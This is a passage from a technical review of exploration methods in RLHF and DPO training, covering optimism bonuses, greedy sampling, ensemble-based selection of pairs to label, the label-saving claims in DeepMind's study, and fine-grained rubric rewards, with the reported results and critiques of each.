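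The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is about 22,000 when $R_{\max}=5$. The error shrinks with the square root of $T$, so the number of rounds needed for a given error grows with the square of that factor, which is almost 500 million. The theorem shows that the data requirement doesn't have to grow exponentially with $1/\beta$, but a developer couldn't use it to plan a labelling budget. Xie and colleagues attribute the factor to the Bradley–Terry model, in which each label adds little information about the size of the reward gap when one answer almost always wins.

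### The test on Llama-3-8B

Xie and colleagues compared XPO with iterative DPO in three rounds of training, starting from a version of Llama-3-8B that had learned to imitate example answers. A preference model labelled the pairs. The only difference between the two methods was the optimism term:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
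| Before preference training | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
| DPO, round 2 | 23.68 | 20.1 | 72.10 |
| XPO, round 2 | 24.65 | 23.2 | 75.51 |
| DPO, round 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |

XPO scored 2.0 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move either score by 3 to 4 points, so these leads could be noise. They leave a fuller evaluation to later work. XPO also did better on GSM8K, where DPO lost its early gains, but across all nine academic tests XPO averaged 59.61 and DPO 59.47, with XPO ahead on five and DPO on four.

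The experiment also differs from the algorithm in the proof. Both answers in each pair came from the current model, and $\beta$ was 0.1, above the limit in the proposition. The strength of the optimism term, $\alpha$, was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. Any benefit from this term in the last round must therefore have carried over from the earlier ones.

Another model in the comparison was trained with a simpler exploration method, which generated eight answers per prompt and paired the best with the worst. This method used four times as many answers as XPO. The model scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, ahead of XPO on one benchmark and behind on the other.

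### Similar bonuses, and one that cancels out

Two other groups published similar methods, Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM) and value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), at almost the same time. Both start from a reward model and choose scores that fit the labels while also making the best achievable objective as high as possible. The term that adds this second aim is called an exploratory bonus, and it leads to optimistic scores for answers whose quality is uncertain.

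Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that the bonus has no effect in its basic form. For a given reward function, the best achievable objective on a prompt is

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

As in DPO, one can then replace $r$ with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The expectation becomes the sum of all the model's probabilities, which is 1, so the bonus is always zero. The problem can also be seen by adding 10 to every score, which raises the bonus by 10 without changing any comparison or the trained model.

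They also prove that the bonus discourages exploration when one of several common measures of distance, such as the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, replaces the KL penalty. With these measures, the bonus is highest when the trained model is identical to the reference model.

This is a serious criticism of the basic formula, but it doesn't apply to the methods in use. According to Li and Yan, VPO measures every score relative to the average under a fixed calibration model, so adding a constant to all the scores gains nothing. SELM does something similar with the reference model's answers. Li and colleagues accept that the bonuses work as implemented, and that SELM and XPO end up with the same one, the average log-probability of the reference model's answers. But they object that these adjustments work only with the KL penalty. They also point out that VPO's calibration model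 is not available in practice, so VPO substitutes the losing answers, which don't meet the condition in its theory.

### The general exploratory bonus

Li and colleagues state that a bonus should push up an answer's probability more strongly the less often earlier models sampled it. They define a family of bonuses that meet this condition, called the general exploratory bonus. With the KL penalty, the simplest version is the average of $-\pi(y\mid x)$ over the reference model's answers. It pushes down every answer in proportion to how often the reference model gives it, so rare answers are pushed down least and gain probability overall. The bonuses that SELM, XPO and VPO use in practice also belong to this family.

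The team ran three rounds of training with each method and the KL penalty. The table shows win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| General exploratory bonus, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The older bonuses scored within 1.5 points of DPO, and none clearly beat it on both models. The new bonus did slightly better. Over five runs, its average lead over DPO was 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and 1.0 to 1.7 on Llama, with standard deviations of about one point. The researchers repeated runs only for DPO and their own method, and they reported their main results at the best of several bonus strengths.

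It's less certain that exploration caused the gain. The model trained with the bonus sampled more answers that the reference model rarely gives. But the share of distinct word sequences in its answers, a common measure of variety, was at most 1.4% higher than DPO's. GPT-4 rated its answers about as coherent as DPO's.

The researchers also applied the bonus only to the losing answer in each pair, to avoid lowering the probability of the winners. They argue that this preserves exploration because losing answers lie in low-probability regions. That argument seems backwards, because the bonus lowers the probability of the answers it acts on and so would encourage exploration only if those answers were common. A stronger push against losing answers may explain part of the improvement.

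### Informative and uninformative comparisons

Li and Yan criticise the same methods for a different reason. Even if a bonus correctly identifies the uncertain answers, the pairs chosen for labelling may not reduce the uncertainty.

They show this for VPO with three answers. One is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. The reference model gives each a third of the time. Suppose the calibration model always gives the good answer. The bonus then favours the two bad answers, because nobody has compared either of them with the good one. But VPO takes both answers in a pair from the current model, which now gives only bad answers, so it compares the bad answers with each other. If scores can range up to ten times $\beta$, there is at least a 16% chance that this continues for about 11,000 rounds. Passive sampling from the reference model would have produced the good answer almost immediately.

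XPO and SELM avoid this by comparing each new answer with one from the reference model. That fails when the reference model is poor. Suppose the reference model nearly always gives an answer worth 0, and two rare answers are worth 10 and 8. Both rare answers beat the common one almost every time, so the labels don't show which of them is better. If the reference model gives each rare answer once in 10,000 tries, then by the theorem this can last 10,000 rounds with a probability of at least 1/64. The theorem only guarantees a shortfall of at least 0.01, but with $\beta=0.1$ the actual shortfall in this example is about 0.93, because the model splits its answers between the two rare ones.

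The repair is to compare an answer from the current model with one from the model of the previous round. Both models improve over time, so the comparisons come to be between good answers. In the example, the answer worth 10 would beat the one worth 8 in 88% of comparisons. Li and Yan prove that the total shortfall over $T$ rounds then grows in proportion to

$$\kappa^{\beta}\,T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

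apart from factors that are polynomial in the number of answers and the reward range. The number $\kappa$ measures how strongly the reference model favours worse answers over better ones. With $\kappa=10{,}000$ and $\beta=0.02$, the factor $\kappa^\beta$ is only 1.2. The exponential dependence on the reward range also disappears, so that part of XPO's guarantee comes from its choice of pairs and not only from the Bradley–Terry model.

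However, progress is slower for larger $\beta$, with the exponent of $T$ rising from ½ when $\beta$ is zero to ⅔ when $\beta$ is 1. The result also applies only to a single prompt with a fixed list of answers. The bound grows with the square of the length of that list, and for text the list would be astronomically long.

### The case for greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that training can do without an exploration bonus, which is the strongest challenge to deliberate exploration. Their algorithm collects pairs as XPO does, with one answer from the current model and one from the reference model. It then fits a reward function to all the labels and moves to the model that is best under that function, without adding a bonus to the fitted scores. "Greedy" refers to this last step, and the model still samples its answers at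 random instead of always choosing the most likely one.

The proof relies on the KL penalty. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the best model's probability for any answer between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times the reference model's. With $\beta=1$, for example, no answer becomes more than about 2.7 times rarer or more common. The model therefore keeps sampling every kind of answer that the reference model gives, and these samples eventually correct mistakes in its fitted scores. In ordinary reinforcement learning without the penalty, the best strategy usually picks one option every time, and a learner that relies on its early estimates can permanently abandon a good option.

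Wu and colleagues show that the total shortfall over $T$ rounds is at most a constant times

$$e^{1/\beta}\,d\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, and $d$, the eluder dimension, measures how often a new comparison can still be surprising after all the earlier ones. One of the candidates must be the true reward function. A similar result holds for preferences that no hidden scores can explain. Growth with $\log T$ is much slower than growth with $\sqrt T$, so over a long enough run this guarantee is better than XPO's.

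The result looks like a contradiction of the proposition about online DPO, but the two are compatible because of the factor $e^{1/\beta}$:

| $\beta$ | Rounds for which passive sampling can fail | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ in the greedy guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposition does not apply | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | Proposition does not apply | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 490 million |
| 0.02 | 259 | $5\times10^{21}$ |
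| 0.01 | 134,000 | $3\times10^{43}$ |

The proposition gives a number of rounds for which training can fail, and the greedy algorithm's guarantee doesn't rule out failure for far longer. In the two-answer example, the greedy algorithm can get stuck for as long as online DPO, because it begins by drawing both answers from the reference model, and a pair of identical answers doesn't help it choose between reward functions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the factor comes from leaving out optimism. Leaving it out lets their method avoid the heavy computation that estimating uncertainty often requires.

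The experiments simulate randomly drawn prompts with six fixed answers and $\beta=1$. The total shortfall grew at a similar rate under greedy sampling and two strengths of optimism, and was slightly larger for greedy sampling at the end. This supports the theory where it is strongest, since at $\beta=1$ the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is small and even the ideal model gives no answer more than 2.7 times as often as the reference model does. The simulations don't test small values of $\beta$, where the proposition predicts problems.

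### Tests in which the best answer is rare

Li and colleagues ran two experiments closer to that case. In the first, a simple model chose among 1,000 options and initially rarely picked the best one. It drew 64 samples at each of 5,000 training steps, or 320,000 in all. With DPO, the model never sampled the best option, so it settled on an inferior one. With all three versions of the general exploratory bonus, it found the best option and concentrated on it.

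The second experiment used mathematics problems and the model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers discarded about 5,000 problems that the model could solve within two attempts and trained on the remaining 12,000. A program checked the solutions, and each pair contained a correct one and a wrong one. They then measured how often at least one of 16 attempts at a new problem was correct:

| Method | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
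|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8% | 57.8% | 23.2% |
| General exploratory bonus, three versions | 92.8–93.0% | 64.6–65.8% | 28.2–29.5% |

These gains are larger than those on chat, which fits the idea that a bonus helps most when good answers are hard to find. But measuring success within 16 attempts favours varied answers, and a user who asks once might see less improvement. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems. The filter selected only loosely for rarity, since a problem the model solves 30% of the time has about an even chance of going unsolved in two attempts. Most correct answers in this test were probably far more common than the one in 10,000 that makes passive sampling so slow.

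## How many labels exploration saves

Exploration bonuses change the training loss to favour unfamiliar answers. A developer can also explore when collecting labels, by generating extra answers and sending annotators only the pair whose label should be most informative. The usual measure of success is then the number of labels needed to reach a given quality. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind combined this approach with online training, and report that the combination needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000.

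### Producing varied answers

A language model gives every possible next token a score, divides the scores by a number called the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. A higher temperature makes the output more varied. If three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 2 changes them to 52%, 28% and 20%, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 91%, 7% and 2%. A high temperature also makes nonsense more likely, because the model draws from the flatter probabilities at every token.

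Top-k sampling limits this risk by drawing only from the $k$ most likely tokens. With $k=1$ the model always gives the same answer to a prompt. Asghari and colleagues used $k=1$ to test their models and $k=5$ to produce answers for labelling. With $k=5$, an answer that needs a token the model ranks sixth can't appear, however many samples are drawn, until training moves that token into the top five.

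Drawing more samples per prompt takes more computing time but no extra labels. If the model gives an answer one time in 100, that answer turns up among two samples 2% of the time, among 16 samples 15% and among 100 samples 63%. An answer that the model gives one time in 10,000 turns up among 16 samples only 0.16% of the time, so this method helps with uncommon answers but not with very rare ones.

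Many samples from one model differ only in wording. Song describes verbalized sampling, which prompts the model for several plausible answers and an estimate of how likely each one is. Developers can also filter the samples to keep good answers that are rare, or reward the model for novelty as well as usefulness.

### Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble

Sixteen candidate responses make 120 possible pairs, and many of them aren't worth labeling. For example, one of the DeepMind prompts asks whether a remark about the water in vegetables is positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would teach the reward model almost nothing, but comparing "positive" with "Neutral" would show which reading of the remark is right.

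To find such pairs automatically, Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks, called heads, to the reward model. Each head scores every answer by adding two parts, one that training adjusts to fit the labels and one whose random starting weights never change. Because all the heads fit the same labels, they give similar scores to answers like those already labelled. On unfamiliar answers, their random parts make the scores differ. The heads add less than 5% to the model's size.

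The spread of the heads' predictions separates two situations that look the same on average. Here are three pairs with invented predictions from four heads:

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first answer wins | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good answers | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A good answer and a bad one | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Two answers of an unfamiliar kind | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 0.16 |

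The first and third pairs have the same average, but a label would be informative only for the third. If the first answer wins, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the heads that predicted 10% nine times as hard as those that predicted 90%, so the predictions move together. The DeepMind algorithm labels whichever of the 120 pairs has the highest variance:

$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'}\;\mathrm{Var}_z\Big[\sigma\big(r_z(x,y)-r_z(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

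where $r_z$ is the score from head $z$.

### Other rules for choosing the pair

Some methods instead choose pairs with a large margin, where one answer looks clearly better. *ActiveDPO* (2025) points out that these pairs become less useful for training the reward model as it improves, because it already predicts their labels correctly. They are still useful for training the language model, which learns most from a strong contrast. The DeepMind team therefore used both kinds of pair. Annotators labeled the pairs with the highest variance, and the language model also trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers, which needed no label.

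Double Thompson sampling picks two answers that each have some chance of being the best. It draws one head at random and takes the answer that head scores highest, then draws more heads until one scores a different answer highest. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared this rule with the variance rule while keeping the language model fixed. The variance rule did very well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting answers that earlier labels had shown to be poor. In the newer experiment the language model improves during training, so poor answers probably drop out of the 16 candidates by themselves. This explanation is untested because Asghari and colleagues did not include double Thompson sampling in that experiment.

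The best rule also depends on who supplies the labels. Users of a live product read both answers, so both should be good, but paid annotators can read a bad answer without harm if the comparison is informative. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*. Double Thompson sampling gave the best answers during training and the variance rule gave the worst, but the variance rule produced a better final model than double Thompson sampling. The best final model came from a mixture of the two, which chose one answer by Thompson sampling and the other for its uncertainty relative to the first.

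Asghari and colleagues at DeepMind call their method information-directed exploration. The name resembles that of an older method, information-directed sampling, which weighs the reward a choice is expected to lose against the information it provides. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) illustrates the older method with a newcomer's trip to a building's directory, which is never on the shortest route but shows where to go. Thompson sampling would never lead to that trip because it only selects actions that might be the best. Information-directed exploration, by contrast, selects choices only for the information they provide, regardless of the reward lost.

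### Four algorithms on one model

The DeepMind team started from a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma that had been trained on example answers but not on preferences. They used 200,000 different prompts for training, covering subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, another 1,000 to choose settings, and 1,000 more for the final evaluation. They collected one label per training prompt, in batches of 64. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback supplied the labels in place of human annotators.

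| Algorithm | Source of the labelled answers | Pair labelled | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Random | Fit the reward model to all the labels, then train the language model |
| Periodic | The latest model, renewed every 400 batches (25,600 labels) | Random | Repeat offline training from the beginning on all the labels so far |
| Online | The current model | Two of 16 answers at random | Update both models slightly after every batch |
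| Information-directed exploration | The current model | The highest-variance pair of 16 answers | As online, and also update the heads |

In all four, the reward model estimates the chance $p$ that one answer beats another, and training raises or lowers the first answer's probability in proportion to $p-\tfrac12$. A penalty keeps the language model close to an average of its own recent versions. Because that average moves, the penalty slows the model's change more than it limits how far the model can eventually move.

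Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got sharply worse, which Asghari and colleagues call tanking. They prevented it with the "affirmative nudge", a small positive number $\epsilon$ added to every training signal:

$$\Big(p(y\succ y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the first answer a 60% chance of winning. Training uses each pair in both orders, so without the nudge the two answers receive signals of +0.10 and −0.10. A nudge of 0.02, chosen here for illustration, changes these to +0.12 and −0.08.

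Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but don't explain why. A likely reason is that, without it, the two signals always add up to zero, so training pushes only on the gap between the answers and both can become less likely, as happens with DPO. The nudge adds a push towards both answers. On average, this favours the tokens that top-5 sampling can draw over the ones it leaves out, which should keep the model from drifting towards unlikely text. They also tried lowering the learning rate and returning to a version saved before the collapse, but both gave worse models.

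### What produced the tenfold saving

The team measured the win rate, the average chance that the simulated annotator prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach a win rate that offline training needed more than 200,000 to match. At 64 labels per batch, 20,000 labels is about 313 updates.

Online updating and exploration both contributed to the savings. Asghari and colleagues conclude that each brings enormous gains, but they show the separate contributions only as curves on a graph and don't give a label saving for either. Comparing the third and fourth algorithms is a fairly clean test of exploration, because little changes except how the pair is chosen. The fourth algorithm's heads are also larger networks than the single linear layer in the other algorithms, but the team found that a larger head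 did not help those algorithms.

The gain attributed to online updating is harder to interpret, because the offline and online algorithms differ in more than how recently the answers were generated. Only the online versions use the nudge, and they also train on more pairs per label. For each batch of 64 labels, the online algorithm draws 16 answers to each of 128 prompts and trains on 512 ordered pairs, most of them scored only by the reward model. The offline algorithm trains its language model on one random pair per prompt, in both orders, which gives 128 ordered pairs for a batch of 64 prompts. An offline method that also contrasted the best and worst of 16 answers might have narrowed the gap.

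Updating the language model directly from the labels, without a reward model, improved somewhat on offline training but did not come close to the full online algorithm. This limits what the experiment implies for online DPO, which also updates directly from labels.

Exploration saves labels but requires more computation. The online algorithm generates 32 answers for every label, compared with two when a developer labels random pairs. The extra computation is worthwhile when people do the labelling, but not when a cheap model does. The online algorithm also requires annotators who can respond after every 64 comparisons, while commercial vendors usually deliver labels in weekly batches. The periodic algorithm would fit that schedule better.

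### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that exploration with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation. No run used more than 200,000 labels. The team fitted the following curve to the win rates of both methods and extended it:

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, and each method has its own $a$ and $b$. Two methods have the same win rate when their values of $(n/a)^b$ are equal, so the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ exploration labels grows in proportion to $n$ raised to the power $b_{\text{explore}}/b_{\text{offline}}$. Going from 20,000 to 1 million exploration labels multiplies $n$ by 50 and the matching number of offline labels by 5,000, from about 200,000 to 1 billion, which requires a power of about 2.2. With a power of 1.8, the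 saving at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold, so a modest error in the fitted curves changes the estimated saving by a factor of more than four.

The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times more labels than the team used and assumes that both methods can approach a win rate of 100%. The group's earlier experiments, reported by Dwaracherla and colleagues, give a reason to doubt that win rates can rise that far, because every method's win rate appeared to level off. They attributed this to the fixed size of the reward model, which limits how much it can learn from any number of labels. If offline training levels off below the win rate that exploration reaches, no number of offline labels would match it, and a ratio between the two label counts would be meaningless. If exploration levels off first, the saving would stop growing.

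### An annotator that follows the formula

The main weakness of the experiment is that its labels come from a simulated annotator instead of people. The annotator scores both answers and picks a winner at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner's reward model uses the same formula, so its assumption about how labels arise is exactly right.

The labels are still noisy. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a simulator that worked in the same way and found that when it labelled a pair twice, the two labels matched only 62% of the time on average. This is about what one would see if the better answer won three times in four. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another more than 62% of the time, so the DeepMind simulator is not obviously too consistent. But its randomness has a convenient form, because its labels don't depend on the order of the answers, who is judging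 or what the judge takes "helpful" to mean.

Real labels can depend on all of these. Every head has to use the formula even if people's choices don't follow it, so with enough labels all the heads can settle on the same wrong scores. The variance would then be close to zero, and the algorithm would stop collecting labels for pairs that it gets wrong. Random noise doesn't cause this problem, because heads that all settle on 50% for a true toss-up are correct.

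Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are more likely to carry over to people because their simulator, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is far larger than the model being trained, so its choices are more complex than anything the learner could produce. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the task was too easy, but it doesn't address vague or inconsistent preferences, because the simulator's choices still come from scores. The simulator also supplied the final win rates, so the experiment could not show whether people would like the resulting answers.

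In one small test, Liu and colleagues got more variable results when they replaced a reward model that always preferred the higher-scoring answer with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which suggests that the labeller matters. An earlier exploration method, active preference learning (APL), which chooses pairs by the margin between DPO's implied rewards, learned quickly at first but eventually fell behind ordinary online training. *ActiveDPO* also predicts that different selection methods will perform about equally on very noisy datasets.

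### Smaller savings in other studies

Asghari and colleagues describe earlier gains as twofold to fivefold, but that range isn't directly comparable with their own figure because the studies use different baselines.

The DeepMind figure is relative to offline training, while Liu and colleagues measured their two- to fivefold saving against online training with random pairs. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise forum posts, choosing pairs with an ensemble and using randomly drawn ensemble heads to label some extra pairs. Their method did best at every size, but older exploration methods became less useful as the models grew. APL clearly saved labels at 1 billion parameters but did no better than random pairs at 6.9 billion. XPO helped a little at the smallest size but not at the larger ones.

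*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) asks for a label only when the model is uncertain which answer the labeler would prefer. Otherwise, training uses the model's own prediction as the label. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a public dataset of 62,000 pairs, the method used about half the labels and scored 0.35 percentage points higher than DPO on a set of academic tests. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024), a reward model trained on the most uncertain 5% of pairs was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%.

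| Study | Baseline | Reported saving in labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | DPO with every pair labelled | About 2 times |
| Liu and colleagues | Online training on random pairs | 2 to 5 times |
| *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* | Reward model trained on random pairs | More than 8 times |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Random pairs, with a fixed language model | About 10 times |
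| Asghari and colleagues | Offline training | More than 10 times |

The fourth row is the best evidence that choosing pairs well can save many labels without online updating. The language model in that study never changed. It wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. The saving is measured at the quality that random pairs reached with 30,000 labels, and the labels again came from a simulator.

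*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports the opposite result for online DPO, with little or no benefit from selecting pairs. It suggests that a complicated selection rule is redundant because modern models already produce a rich enough set of answers and have learned enough in pretraining. Scale alone doesn't explain the disagreement, since the experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters, close to the size of the DeepMind model. The selection method might explain it. The study tested only one method, which chose prompts by entropy and then filtered pairs by reward margin, whereas the DeepMind team used the variance across an ensemble. The training algorithms also differed, and DPO lacks the separate reward model that the DeepMind team found necessary.

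### More data without exploration

Asghari and colleagues argue that buying more preference labels doesn't work well with current methods. They cite *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that even a large increase in preference data brings little. But the plateau in that paper mostly concerns training prompts rather than labels. Hou and colleagues fixed the reward model and gave the language model more than 200,000 prompts to practise on. The reward kept rising, but scores on mathematics and coding improved quickly at first and then hardly at all.

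More answers per prompt had a similar effect. A 9-billion-parameter language model averaged 50.7 on five academic tests before PPO training. Training with a 32-billion-parameter reward model raised the average to 53.5 with four answers per prompt and 53.6 with 16. On a test of general chat, training with 16 answers gave a markedly lower score than training with fewer.

Reward models did improve with more data. Hou and colleagues trained them on solutions to up to 11,000 mathematics questions and found that, for the same amount of data, more questions helped more than additional solutions to each question. Quality rose almost linearly with the number of questions. These labels marked solutions as right or wrong, so the result may not hold for preference labels. It does fit the DeepMind design, in which every label goes to a new prompt.

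*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably lowered performance, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts. Both studies concern what the language model is trained on after the reward model is ready, so they don't show how much a developer would gain from more preference labels. Neither tested uncertainty-guided labelling. They do suggest that poor prompts could also limit exploration, because the DeepMind algorithm chooses only the answers. Asghari and colleagues list choosing the prompts as future work.

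### Starting from labels that already exist

The DeepMind algorithm starts its reward model without any preference labels, although large public datasets of them exist. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) propose using existing labels to shorten exploration. Their method has the same name as the one by Song and colleagues but works very differently.

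In each round, the method of Bose and colleagues collects one new labelled pair, as XPO does, and draws $\gamma$ pairs from the old dataset. It then chooses the next model by minimising XPO's loss on the old and new pairs together. With $\gamma=0$ the method is XPO. If $\gamma$ is too large, the old data dominates and hinders exploration, and if it is too small, the method underuses the old labels.

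The theory shows where the saving comes from. Suppose an answer's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. The old pairs reveal some combinations of these weights well, because the answers in them differ in the relevant ways, and leave $d_{\text{hyb}}$ combinations poorly determined. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the shortfall after $T$ new labels is at most a constant times

$$R_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{d\cdot d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}}$$

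where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. In the worst case, no purely online or purely offline method can do better than a constant times $\sqrt{d^2/T}$. If the old data leaves only 10 of 100 combinations undetermined, the term under the root is ten times smaller, so the bound suggests a tenfold saving in new labels. The old answers don't have to be good. Comparisons between mediocre answers still help if they differ in ways that matter.

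However, the exponential factor appears only in the bound for the hybrid method. When $R_{\max}=1$, the factor is about 7.4. The number of labels grows with the square of this factor, so it could cancel out up to a 55-fold reduction in labels. The proof therefore shows an advantage for the hybrid method only when the old data covers nearly everything.

The only experiment is a simulation without a language model, using 500 possible answers, 100 features and 500 old pairs. Offline methods trained on the old pairs did poorly. The hybrid method used the same pairs and then explored, and it came closer to the best achievable result than purely online methods with the same total number of labels. This comparison is cautious because the total includes the old labels, which a developer may already have.

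None of these studies combined old labels with the DeepMind method on a real language model. A developer could first fit the 100 heads to a public dataset, then collect new labels only where the heads' predictions still differ. That would work best if the old annotators had judged by the standard the developer wants now. If they had favoured long answers, for example, all the heads would start out scoring long answers higher, and the variance rule would rarely select the comparisons that could correct this.

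## Replacing one verdict with several criteria

Even if developers choose better pairs to label, each label still records only which answer won. Fine-grained feedback splits that verdict into several smaller judgments, so a developer can see which qualities an answer has or lacks.

Annotators can label qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately. They can also label individual passages, for example by marking the sentence that contains a false claim, as CH-Wang and colleagues had their annotators do. A third approach is to write the standards in advance as a rubric. A rubric meant for every prompt can contain only general items such as "makes no unsupported claims", while one written for a single prompt can list the facts that a good answer has to include. A person or, more often in training, a language model then checks the answer against each item.

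### One answer, judged both ways

In the blue sky example, an annotator who gives a single verdict picks answer A, which explains the scattering of light, over the vague answer B.

Suppose that the developer instead writes five criteria for this prompt, gives each a weight, and has a grader mark each one as met (1) or not met (0):

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that air molecules scatter sunlight | 5 | 1 | 0 |
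| Mentions that blue light scatters most | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Contains nothing false | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps to one sentence | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves no technical word unexplained | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, uses a common formula for the reward, the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k} w_k\,s_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is its mark. A scores $(5+4+3+2)/15=0.93$ and B scores $(3+2+1)/15=0.40$. The developer now knows that A did better on the explanation and worse on plain language, and that A meets nearly all the criteria.

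These scores are cardinal only within one prompt. Every total runs from 0 to 1, so a perfect answer about a drug overdose scores no higher than a perfect answer about the sky, and the scores can't resolve trade-offs between the two requests. The result also depends on the weights, and B would win if the weight on unexplained words were above 9.

### Marking errors instead of picking winners

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of training on such judgments in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. The task was to answer each question in a paragraph, using passages supplied with it. They trained a small model, T5-large, to imitate 1,000 written answers, then had annotators mark three kinds of error in its output: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable statements; and missing information. They then trained a separate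 reward model to detect each kind.

One of their illustrations shows how the rewards work. The question is whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model answers that it takes longer, which is wrong, and then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer −0.35. The fine-grained rewards are:

| Part of the answer | Relevance | Facts | Completeness |
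|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | +0.3 | −0.5 | |
| Second sentence | +0.3 | +0.5 | |
| Whole answer | | | +0.3 |

Each reward goes to the last token of the text it applies to, so the reinforcement learning algorithm can discourage a false sentence without also discouraging a true one.

The separate judgments were easier for reward models to learn than overall preferences. The reward model for completeness ranked two answers correctly 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for one trained on overall preferences. Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question, but the annotators who gave preferences compared four answers, while those who marked errors read only one.

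Wu and colleagues then had people compare the trained models on 200 questions. The fine-grained model gave more complete answers than the model trained on preferences in 19.5% of cases and less complete ones in 9.5%. It also made fewer errors of both other kinds than the preference-trained model, whose answers had become more repetitive and irrelevant during preference training. On overall quality, the fine-grained model won 30.5% of comparisons and lost 24.5% (61 to 49), a lead small enough to be chance.

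The experiment changed two things at once, making the rewards both separate and local. A second experiment, on toxic text, tested local rewards alone. It had only one kind of error, and the same program scored either the whole text or the change in toxicity after each sentence. The toxicity of the worst of four sampled texts averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the sentence-level reward. Locating the error helped, at least for a kind that a program can detect reliably.

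### Criteria that pull against each other

With several rewards, a developer has to decide how much each one counts. Wu and colleagues varied only the weight on relevance and left the other two alone:

| Weight on relevance | Average length | Relevant clauses | Factual sentences | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

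The scores come from the same reward models used in training, but they show a real trade-off. Adding background from the passages makes answers more complete and accurate, but the relevance reward discourages the extra text. When the researchers removed that reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages.

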